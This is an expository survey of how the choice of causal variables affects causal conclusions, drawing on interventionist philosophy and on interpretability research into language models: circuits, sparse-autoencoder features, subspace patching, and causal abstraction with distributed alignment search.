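A modeller who is free to add variables needs criteria for choosing them. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, defends several. He is an interventionist, so he understands causal claims as claims about what would happen under interventions. One criterion is that it should be possible to set each variable independently of the others, and the two "hello" variables fail it. He also favours variables that people can actually manipulate and measure, and variables that allow a sparse model, with few causal connections. The relationships among the variables should be stable, which means they continue to hold when background conditions change.

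Interventions on a variable must also be well defined. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, a standard example of a variable unsuited to being a cause. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one that raises the risk of heart disease and one that lowers it. Raising total cholesterol by ten points has no definite effect on that risk, because the effect depends on which kind goes up.

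Whether a variable is suitable can depend on the effect being explained. In the toy network, the sum S = A + B is a good variable for explaining Y, since Y = min(1, S) whichever inputs make up the sum. If the output were A − B instead, S would have the same problem as total cholesterol, because setting S to 1 could mean A = 1 and B = 0, which gives an output of 1, or the reverse, which gives −1.

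One objection is that such criteria make causation depend on the researcher's interests. Woodward replies that the relevant goals are broad, such as causal explanation as opposed to prediction. Once a researcher has adopted a goal, the system under study determines which variables serve it. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) points out that Woodward's 2003 definition of causation was relative to a set of variables, and that in 2008 he removed this relativity from his most general notion of cause. The paper favours keeping it, because what one can conclude about manipulating the system depends on which factors count as open to intervention.

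The criteria can also conflict. The three-variable rock model has two arrows and the five-variable model has five, so sparseness favours the model that cannot separate Suzy from Billy. But the larger model captures dependencies the smaller one misses, which is the reason to prefer it. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that Woodward's 2003 account, which predates his paper on variable choice, had no effective constraints on variables. As a result, she argues, it either cannot prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations that are too abstract.

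Woodward and others also hold that a model should represent only serious possibilities. This would settle the train case if a blocked track is not a serious possibility, because the model would then leave out RB. But someone has to decide which possibilities are serious. McDonald notes that if this depends on people, then actual causation does too, even if the underlying causal structure does not. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, instead bases the choice of variables on the limits of the available data, measurements and modelling techniques. Those limits narrow the choice much less in a neural network than in most sciences, because a researcher with the weights can read and overwrite every activation.

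The verdict can change even when the inputs are recoded without losing information. We can describe the toy network's inputs by A and a new variable D, which is 1 if A and B are equal and 0 if they differ. Every combination of A and D is possible, and together they determine B. The output becomes Y = max(A, 1 − D). In the actual case A = D = 1, and setting A to 0 with D unchanged gives Y = 0. So A = 1 is now a but-for cause, although it was not one when the variables were A and B. If we describe the inputs by B and D instead, B = 1 is a but-for cause by the same calculation.

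This happens because changing A while holding D fixed forces B to change too, so an intervention on one variable in the new model alters two inputs of the network. Preferring variables that match separately manipulable parts would rule this out, but requiring the variables to be independent would not.

Hall used a similar recoding to argue that some causal conclusions are silly, even relative to a model. Halpern disagrees, and gives a case where it is natural to use a variable for whether two people agree. David reports that Edward supports the Democrats. Xavier learns only that Betty and Edward have the same preference, and reports that. A record-keeper combines the two reports and lists Betty as a Democrat, so David's report about Edward is a cause of Betty's entry. Networks can also contain signals that two things match. For example, duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small send one when a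 name repeats.

### Gallow's model-invariant theory

One could look for a definition of causation whose verdicts stay the same when different variables are chosen, instead of ranking variables. Gallow (2018) proposes such a theory in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*. Its central requirement, model invariance, is that if two correct models both contain C and E, then C is a cause of E in both or in neither. Two further principles describe how to remove "inessential" variables from a correct model to get another correct model.

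- A variable whose value comes from outside the model is inessential if, after replacing it with its actual value, every remaining variable can still take all of its values. A model of a match lighting can leave out oxygen on these grounds.
- An intermediate variable is inessential if it only lengthens a path. It must have one parent and at most one child, with no direct arrow between the two, and the remaining variables must still be able to take all of their values. ("Parent" means a variable in its equation, and "child" a variable whose equation contains it.)

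Gallow says that no existing theory based on causal models, including those of Hitchcock, Halpern and Pearl, and Woodward, meets all three requirements. In one of his examples, neurons either fire (1) or stay dormant (0). Neuron F makes R fire, and R makes E fire. T would make a backup neuron, K, fire, and K would also make E fire, but F blocks K. The equations are R = F, K = min(T, 1 − F) and E = max(R, K), with F = T = 1. Holding K at its actual value of 0 makes E depend on F, so F = 1 is a cause under both the 2005 and modified definitions.

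T is inessential here, and removing it leaves K = 1 − F. K is then inessential too, and removing it gives E = max(R, 1 − F). In this smaller model, setting F to 0 makes E equal 1 whatever value R has. No witness can make E depend on F, so F is no longer a cause under either definition, although it still does exactly what it did before.

Gallow solves this by looking at one equation at a time, with its other inputs held at their actual values. In E = max(R, 1 − F) with F = 1, E depends on R, and in R = F, R depends on F. Linking these dependences makes F a cause of E in both the full and the reduced model. A chain of dependences does not always amount to causation, so Gallow adds restrictions. For example, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The stop depends on his hailing with his left hand rather than not at all, but the bite explains only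 why he used his left hand rather than his right. Because these contrasts do not match, the bite is not a cause of the stop.

The theory also requires specifying which of a variable's values are defaults and which are departures. Gallow starts with a notion of production, in which an unbroken chain of departures connects cause and effect, and weakens it as far as invariance requires. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe the 2021 version of the theory as the strongest competitor to their own.

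Models can give different answers even if invariance holds. In the full neuron model, R is inessential because it only lengthens a path, and removing it leaves E = max(F, K). Removing K as well, while keeping T, gives E = max(T, F), which treats T and F symmetrically. But K has two parents when T is in the model, so it is essential, and Gallow classifies the resulting model as incorrect because it represents T and F as acting on E along separate paths. By the same reasoning, the three-variable rock model is incorrect because it omits BH, which has two parents, BT and SH. Yet that model gets every result about the throws and the bottle right, so one can reject it only by already knowing that a more detailed model contains BH.

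Gallow avoids this difficulty by assuming that a model with one variable per neuron is correct. The same assumption would work for an artificial network described unit by unit, but it doesn't help when the variables are groups or combinations of units. Gallow also acknowledges that the theory is incomplete without an independent account of default values. For his neurons, he takes dormancy as the default. His two principles only remove variables, so they do not connect the description of the toy network in terms of A and B with the one in terms of A and D.

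Another way to avoid choosing a model is to consider all suitable models together. The first part of McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* notes that many analyses count an event as a cause if at least one suitable model supports the claim, while others require every suitable model to support it. If the three-variable rock model is suitable, Billy's throw is a cause under the "at least one" rule and the 2005 definition. If the model that uses one variable to record whose rock hits is suitable, Suzy's throw is not a cause under the "every" rule. If we apply the but-for test to the toy network and allow all three descriptions of its inputs, both inputs are causes under the "at least one" rule and neither is under the "every" rule.

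## Heads, neurons, directions and learned features as variables

Recoding the toy network's inputs can also remove the overdetermination. Let S = A + B, as before, and now let D = A − B. Either pair determines the other, since A = (S + D)/2 and B = (S − D)/2. In the new variables, the hidden unit is H = max(0, 1 − S) and the output is still Y = 1 − H, so D appears in neither equation.

In the actual case A = B = 1, so S = 2 and D = 0. Setting S to 0 with D unchanged gives H = 1 and Y = 0. S = 2 is therefore a but-for cause of Y = 1, and so a cause under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Changing D never affects Y. The network is the same, but the analysis now finds one necessary cause and one irrelevant variable instead of two inputs, neither of which was necessary. The result differs because setting S to 0 while D stays at 0 moves both A and B from 1 to 0, which is the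 joint change that the modified definition required.

This recoding needs inputs that can take values other than 0 and 1. With only those two values, S = 2 forces D to be 0, which breaks the rule that a modeller should be able to set each variable independently. If the inputs can be any numbers, as activations inside a network can, then S = 2 and D = 1 means A = 1.5 and B = 0.5.

Both codings give the same output on every run, and any joint setting of A and B is also a joint setting of S and D, so the equations provide no reason to prefer one coding. Woodward's criteria conflict. Sparseness is a reason to choose S and D, since only S has an arrow to H. Ease of manipulation is a reason to choose A and B if they are, say, two sensors on a machine. It is a weaker reason inside a network, because an experimenter can overwrite the sum of two activations as easily as either one.

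A nonlinear function can be a reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Functions such as max(0, x) act on each neuron's value separately, so the equations of an MLP are simplest with one variable per neuron. Transformers apply no such function to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, and researchers often say that it lacks a privileged basis, meaning a preferred set of axes.

### What each unit lets an experimenter set

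Interpretability researchers have used units of very different sizes as variables. The last column of this table is inferred from how the units are constructed, not from experiments.

| Unit | What the experimenter overwrites | Can the units vary independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The whole output of an attention layer or MLP, or the whole residual stream | Yes |
| Attention head | The output vector of one head | Yes |
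| Neuron | One number inside an MLP | Yes |
| Direction | The activation's projection on a chosen vector | Yes, if no direction is a combination of the others |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One term in a learned sum that approximates the activation | Yes as terms in the sum, no as measurements of the activation |

Even when two directions can vary independently, the usual patch along one also changes the activation's projection on the other unless the two are orthogonal. In the toy network, for example, changing A but not B also changes S.

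A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature or latent, often matches a recognizable concept. The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of up to 98,304 features for residual stream vectors in GPT-2 small, which have 768 numbers each. If a feature's value is a measurement of the activation, 98,304 measurements depend on 768 numbers and cannot all vary independently. If it is a coefficient in the sum, an experimenter can choose every coefficient freely, but running the autoencoder on the resulting activation may give different coefficients.

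Mixing units of different sizes can also break the independence rule. If "the output of attention layer 8" is only a name for the sum of that layer's heads, a causal model cannot include both the layer and all of its heads as variables.

Every unit also has a token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that existing automated methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position, so they are less able to find mechanisms that differ between positions. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their manual study by using heads at particular positions as variables.

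Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how unit size affects a circuit. They studied six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of units, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the units selected for an example when the units were heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. However, the circuits of heads and MLPs were barely task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. This gap was 29.4 points for neuron circuits, though removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani tried sparse-autoencoder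 features in only one model, where the results were similar to those for neurons.

A researcher who uses heads and MLPs as variables will list many of the same causes for addition as for a science question, while one who uses neurons will list different causes for two addition problems. The scoring method also affects which units are listed. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and MLPs with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56 for two different tasks.

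### The dispute over patching along a direction

A network may store a fact such as "the repeated name comes first" along a direction in a layer's activations rather than in any one neuron. To patch along a direction, a researcher replaces the activation's projection onto that direction with the projection from another run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even when the network does not normally use that direction for the task.

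Their construction adds together two directions. One is causally disconnected. The activation differs along it between the two inputs, but moving the activation along it never changes the output. The other is dormant. Moving the activation along it would change the output, but its value is about the same on both inputs. Patching along either direction alone has no effect, but patching along their sum changes the output because the two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, and the patch turns this difference into movement along the dormant direction.

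Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching h₃ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We therefore cannot tell from the output alone which patch acted on the unit that normally carries the signal.

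They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, patching between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. They used an optimization method called distributed alignment search to choose one direction in the neurons of layer 8's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
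|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect under the same test, although "disconnected" is defined more loosely there. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined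 the term by what the three name movers can read.

The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Makelov and colleagues found directions along which patching changes the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to another city. The effect of these patches also depended on a disconnected part of the direction. Makelov and colleagues also showed that such patches are closely related to a common way of editing a model's weights, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

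Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected, because changes in h₂ and h₃ can cancel in 2h₂ + h₃. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

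This calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, though Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss larger. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. The disputed mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because the network has a single output and only one direction affects it, so the test cannot distinguish the mixture from h₃ in this small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where each MLP has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs.

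For their second argument, they recode h₁ and h₂ as a sum and a difference, as with A and B above, so the copying network computes x − x + x. The first and last terms are both copies of the input, and replacing either with 5 makes the output 5. Nothing in the equations makes the last term the real copy. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in this network.

In the toy network, the output Y is 1 both when A = 1 and B = 0 and when A = 0 and B = 1. S is also 1 on both inputs, so it is dormant for this pair, and D is disconnected. Patching A from the second input into the first gives A = B = 0 and Y = 0. Even an ordinary input variable like A is thus an equal mixture of a dormant direction and a disconnected one. If S and D are the right variables, the effect of A is an illusion in Makelov and colleagues' sense, but few people would call it one if A and B are the right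 variables.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, intervening on a residual stream direction changed about 70% of answers as intended, while intervening on an MLP direction changed 4%. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that the fall in logit difference can mislead, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50% without changing any answers. This is less of a concern here because the original logit difference averages about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could change the answer.

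Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the experiment on facts is that each direction came from a single pair of facts and was not tested on others. A direction chosen this way may only force one particular answer.

Researchers still disagree about whether the boundaries between components should limit the choice of variables. Makelov and colleagues think they should, because heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, and a recoding that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They admit that the MLP could contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel out, but consider this unlikely. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the network that a good method should find.

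This disagreement does not affect predictions of what a patch will do, but it matters for claims about what the MLP contributed on an ordinary run. On that question, one result favours Makelov and colleagues. They replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that it reflects something the MLP learned, since one can be found even when the weights are random.

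Component boundaries are not always a good guide to choosing variables. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in layer 8 and found that intervening on any single attention head changed 0% of answers. Intervening on heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, two of the S-inhibition heads, changed less than 20%, while intervening on the output of the whole attention layer changed about 48%. Testing only single heads would therefore suggest that the layer doesn't carry this information.

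### Are learned features unique?

Sparse autoencoders might settle which directions to use as variables if they always found the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes, mostly for the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

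To test completeness, researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the original activations. Some features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had similar ones. Others improved it because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

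A larger dictionary can replace the features of a smaller one instead of just adding to them. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, which can lead it to combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and it needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one to describe the same square.

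The choice of features affects what a researcher can call a cause. If a later part of the network uses only the shape, an experimenter with six features (one for each of three colors and three shapes) can switch off "blue" and "square" separately and find that only "square" matters. With nine features (one for each combination of color and shape), the same activation has only "blue square" active, so the experimenter would identify "blue square" as the cause.

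To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It represented each direction with an average of about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

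The evidence against atomicity is incomplete, because the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. The study also covered only two fairly small language models, and Leask and colleagues do not rule out that another method could find canonical units. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A causal claim about learned features is therefore a claim about features from a dictionary of a particular size.

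### Replacement models

Some methods build a new model out of learned features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of more interpretable features trained to approximate the MLPs. They then trace how the features affect each other on a particular prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

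The software package *circuit-tracer* builds graphs of this kind. Their nodes are the active features, the input tokens and "error nodes", which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. According to *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values for the prompt. This makes the interactions between features linear, so their effects add up.

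The replacement changes some of the structural equations as well as the variables. Halpern required that adding variables leave the old ones' responses to interventions unchanged. A replacement model can reproduce the original's output on a prompt without meeting this requirement. For example, someone who replaced the toy network with the preemption network from the previous section, which has hidden units P and Q, would wrongly conclude that B = 1 was not a cause.

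Freezing attention patterns also leaves out of the graph any effect that works by changing those patterns. On the IOI task, a graph with frozen attention can show the name movers copying "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from "John".

A researcher can check a graph by intervening on the original model. *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to arbitrary values and observe how the output changes. Such a test covers only the interventions tried, but it compares the graph with the model it is meant to explain.

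### When two circuits count as the same

Even with the same units, two extractions can produce different lists of causes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The sequences used tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixed control group, and each model had three extractions per group. The variables were the connections between components, and an automated method removed each connection that had little effect on the output.

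The circuits for different token-frequency bands contained different connections, but much of this variation came from repeating the extraction. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for two circuits from the same band, so token frequency made only a small difference.

The circuits were much more alike in what they did. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five groups, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the added connections came from. Connections specialized for rare or common tokens should have helped much less elsewhere. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five groups were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and a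 full circuit.

Transfer between bands was less even in the largest model. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on more common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer tokens. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement.

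How a researcher groups the connections also affects the result. The researcher can keep only the connections in the circuit, or keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second option raised the accuracy of the core that all five groups share by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, so the same core can look badly incomplete or nearly perfect depending on the grouping.

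The tests can detect differences between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in those models differed in both structure and function. But they did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so their conclusion that there is one mechanism applies only when the variables are components and connections.

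### Changing the outcome

Choosing a different outcome variable can also add causes. In the toy network, H applies max(0, x) to the quantity 1 − A − B, which is −1 when both inputs are 1. Setting A to 0 raises this quantity to 0 but leaves Y at 1. So A = 1 is a but-for cause of the quantity being −1, but not of Y being 1.

Mueller describes a case in which earlier researchers looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that lead Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. They measured the outcome as the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. The circuit they found included a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence. This feature had no incoming connections, so it was unclear how the model computed succession from the prompt.

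Mueller applied the same method but used the succession feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit contained features absent from the original. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the second detect sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the third detect increasing sequences. In another chain, early features detect commas in general and later ones detect only commas within lists of numbers. The new circuit also suggests that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers and less to other ordered lists.

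The original search could miss these features because but-for dependence is not always transitive. In Mueller's example, a boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a number detector can affect the succession feature without measurably affecting the final logits.

Mueller presents this case as an anecdote, and he described the features by inspecting them himself. Using intermediate outcomes also makes circuits grow quickly. The new circuit included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than how the model continues lists. Mueller suggests that someone editing or pruning a model may need only the components that affect its output directly. To predict how the model will behave on new inputs, a researcher should also include at least some of the features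 that produce the intermediate steps.

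## Mapping high-level variables onto a network

Researchers can also choose their variables before they look inside the network. Circuit studies usually find the important components first and then work out what those components compute. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "where-then-what". In the opposite strategy, "what-then-where", a researcher writes down an algorithm that could solve the task, searches the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, and uses causal abstraction to test whether the search has succeeded.

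### Scoring an algorithm against a network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds a and b first. The test has four steps.

1. Write the algorithm as P = a + b with output P + c, and align P with part of the network, such as one hidden unit.
2. Pick a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 8). On the source input, P = 9.
3. Perform the interchange intervention. In the algorithm, set P to 9 during the run on the base input, which gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, give the aligned unit its activation from the source input, and record the output.
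4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of interventions on which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the network has hidden units h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c and outputs their sum, patching h₁ gives 12, as the algorithm predicts. A second network with h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c also outputs the correct sum, but patching h₁ gives 4 + 5 = 9 and patching h₂ gives 1 + 13 = 14, so neither unit plays the role of P.

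If the source input is always the same as the base input, the intervention changes nothing. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the score is then just the network's ordinary accuracy. The score therefore depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher includes, so even a fairly high score can mean little.

The toy network, with H = max(0, 1 − A − B) and Y = 1 − H, shows how this happens. One algorithm for it has a variable V, which is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, and outputs V. If H = 0 stands for V = 1 and H = 1 for V = 0, the algorithm and the network agree on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Another algorithm has a variable U that copies A, and it outputs max(U, B). Aligning U with H gives agreement on 12 of the 16 pairs (75%), even though H cannot stand for U, because H is 0 on both (0, 1) and (1, 1), while U is 0 on (0, 1) and 1 on (1, 1).

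Perfect scores are possible in larger networks. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would carry out their algorithm for matching two pairs of shapes. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. The network and the algorithm agree on all 81² = 6,561 interchange interventions on each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables, and on all 81³ = 531,441 interventions on both together.

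Geiger and colleagues also prove that any alignment that assigns separate groups of network variables to the algorithm's variables amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values within each group. In the toy network, a researcher can get V by merging A and B into a pair and then treating (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) as a single value. When A = B = 1, V is a but-for cause of Y = 1, although neither A nor B is. Choosing an alignment is therefore a way of choosing variables, and it affects which causes are listed in the same way.

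### Distributed alignment search

Such an alignment groups whole neurons, but a network may spread a variable across several. Suppose a third adding network has h₁ = (a + b) + 2c and h₂ = 2(a + b) − c, and outputs 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂, which equals a + b + c. On the same two inputs as before, patching h₁ gives 15.6 and patching h₂ gives 7.4, but replacing only a + b should give 12.

The sum a + b is still there, in a different set of coordinates. It equals (h₁ + 2h₂)/5, and c equals (2h₁ − h₂)/5. These two directions are at right angles. If the researcher changes a + b to 9, leaves c at 3, and converts back to neuron values, then h₁ = h₂ = 15 and the output is 12.

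Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such coordinates automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and how many coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. DAS then multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix, which in effect rotates them. It replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with their values on a source input, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix, but not the network's weights, until the outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

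DAS makes the choice of variables part of the optimisation. A researcher who tests a particular neuron can find out that it was the wrong one, whereas DAS searches for the directions that make the hypothesis fit best. A poor score is therefore evidence against every rotation the search could have found, but a good score is harder to interpret. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) mentions later versions that automate more of the choice, including one that learns how many coordinates to use and another that searches for where the variable is.

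*Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues (journal version 2025) is the main theoretical statement of the approach. It allows any invertible recoding of the activations, not just rotations, as long as an experimenter can set the new variables separately. Geiger and colleagues think a theory should not assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts along straight directions. They treat the claim that a particular recoding is useful as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

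More freedom in the mapping can let a false hypothesis get a perfect score, as the second adding network shows. Suppose this network, with h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c, also has a unit h₃ = b that its output ignores. We can recode the three units without losing information as P = h₁ + h₃ = a + b, Q = h₂ − h₃ = c and R = h₃ = b. Setting P to 9 in the run on (1, 2, 3) and converting back gives h₁ = 7, h₂ = 5 and h₃ = 2, so the output is 12. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs. The hypothesis that the network first adds a and b therefore gets a perfect score, even though the network first adds b and c, and a + b occurs only in the recoding.

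### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions.

- The set of possible inputs is countable. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding.
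- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation of that layer makes the network give that answer. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly all of their tokens.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

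The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activations in a layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore recode the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. Any coordinate is then enough to look up the value of any variable in the algorithm.

An interchange intervention takes coordinates from different runs, often forming a combination that no input produces. The map can convert such a combination back into any activation not already in use. Sutter and colleagues choose an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output, and the third assumption guarantees that one is available. The map therefore contains the algorithm's outputs for all the interventions, and the network only has to be capable of producing them.

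The theorem covers interventions that use values taken from actual inputs, as DAS does. It shows that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore also tested how well trained maps do in practice, using three types:

- an identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are and uses a greedy search to pick the neurons for each variable
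- a linear map, the orthogonal matrix from DAS
- a nonlinear map, a reversible neural network that can be made deeper or wider

The first task was a version of shape matching with vectors instead of shapes. The network, an MLP with three layers of 16 units, learned it almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks both pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer holds the algorithm's variables in the third layer.

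The nonlinear maps did not fit another algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first vector. It scored about 50% with all three types of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, since the activations do seem to contain the vector.

They also tested indirect object identification on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated and so determines the answer. The interventions replaced half of the recoded coordinates in the middle layer.

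| Network | Can it do the task? | Interchange intervention accuracy with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained | Yes | Near perfect in every layer, for algorithms that check one or both pairs |
| MLP, random weights | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Near perfect |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| Pythia, all four sizes, random weights | No | 100% |

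A language model with random weights has learned nothing about names, so its score of 100% cannot mean that it carries out the algorithm. But its activations differ from prompt to prompt, and the map, which was trained on a million interventions labelled with the algorithm's answers, probably learned to turn those differences into the right name. The theorem does not explain this result because it assumes a network that solves the task, so the evidence about networks that cannot do the task comes entirely from the experiments.

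The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every step tested, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. The linear results thus give information about what the model had learned that the eight-layer results do not.

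The results varied somewhat between training runs. Of five more versions of this model trained from different random seeds, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a good alignment, perhaps because they had not tuned the map's training enough.

### Several algorithms for one network

An alignment map that fits one algorithm perfectly may fit another just as well. Sutter and colleagues tested this using two algorithms that always give the same answer on a task with three pairs of vectors. The answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. And-Or-And has a variable for "first and middle pairs match" and another for "middle and last pairs match", and returns True if either is true. And-Or has a variable for "middle pair matches" and another for "first or last pair matches", and returns True if both are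 true.

They differ in which variables are but-for causes. Suppose all three pairs match. In And-Or-And, both intermediate variables are true and either is enough for the outcome. The outcome is therefore overdetermined, as in the toy network with A = B = 1, and neither variable is a but-for cause. In And-Or, both variables are needed, so both are but-for causes.

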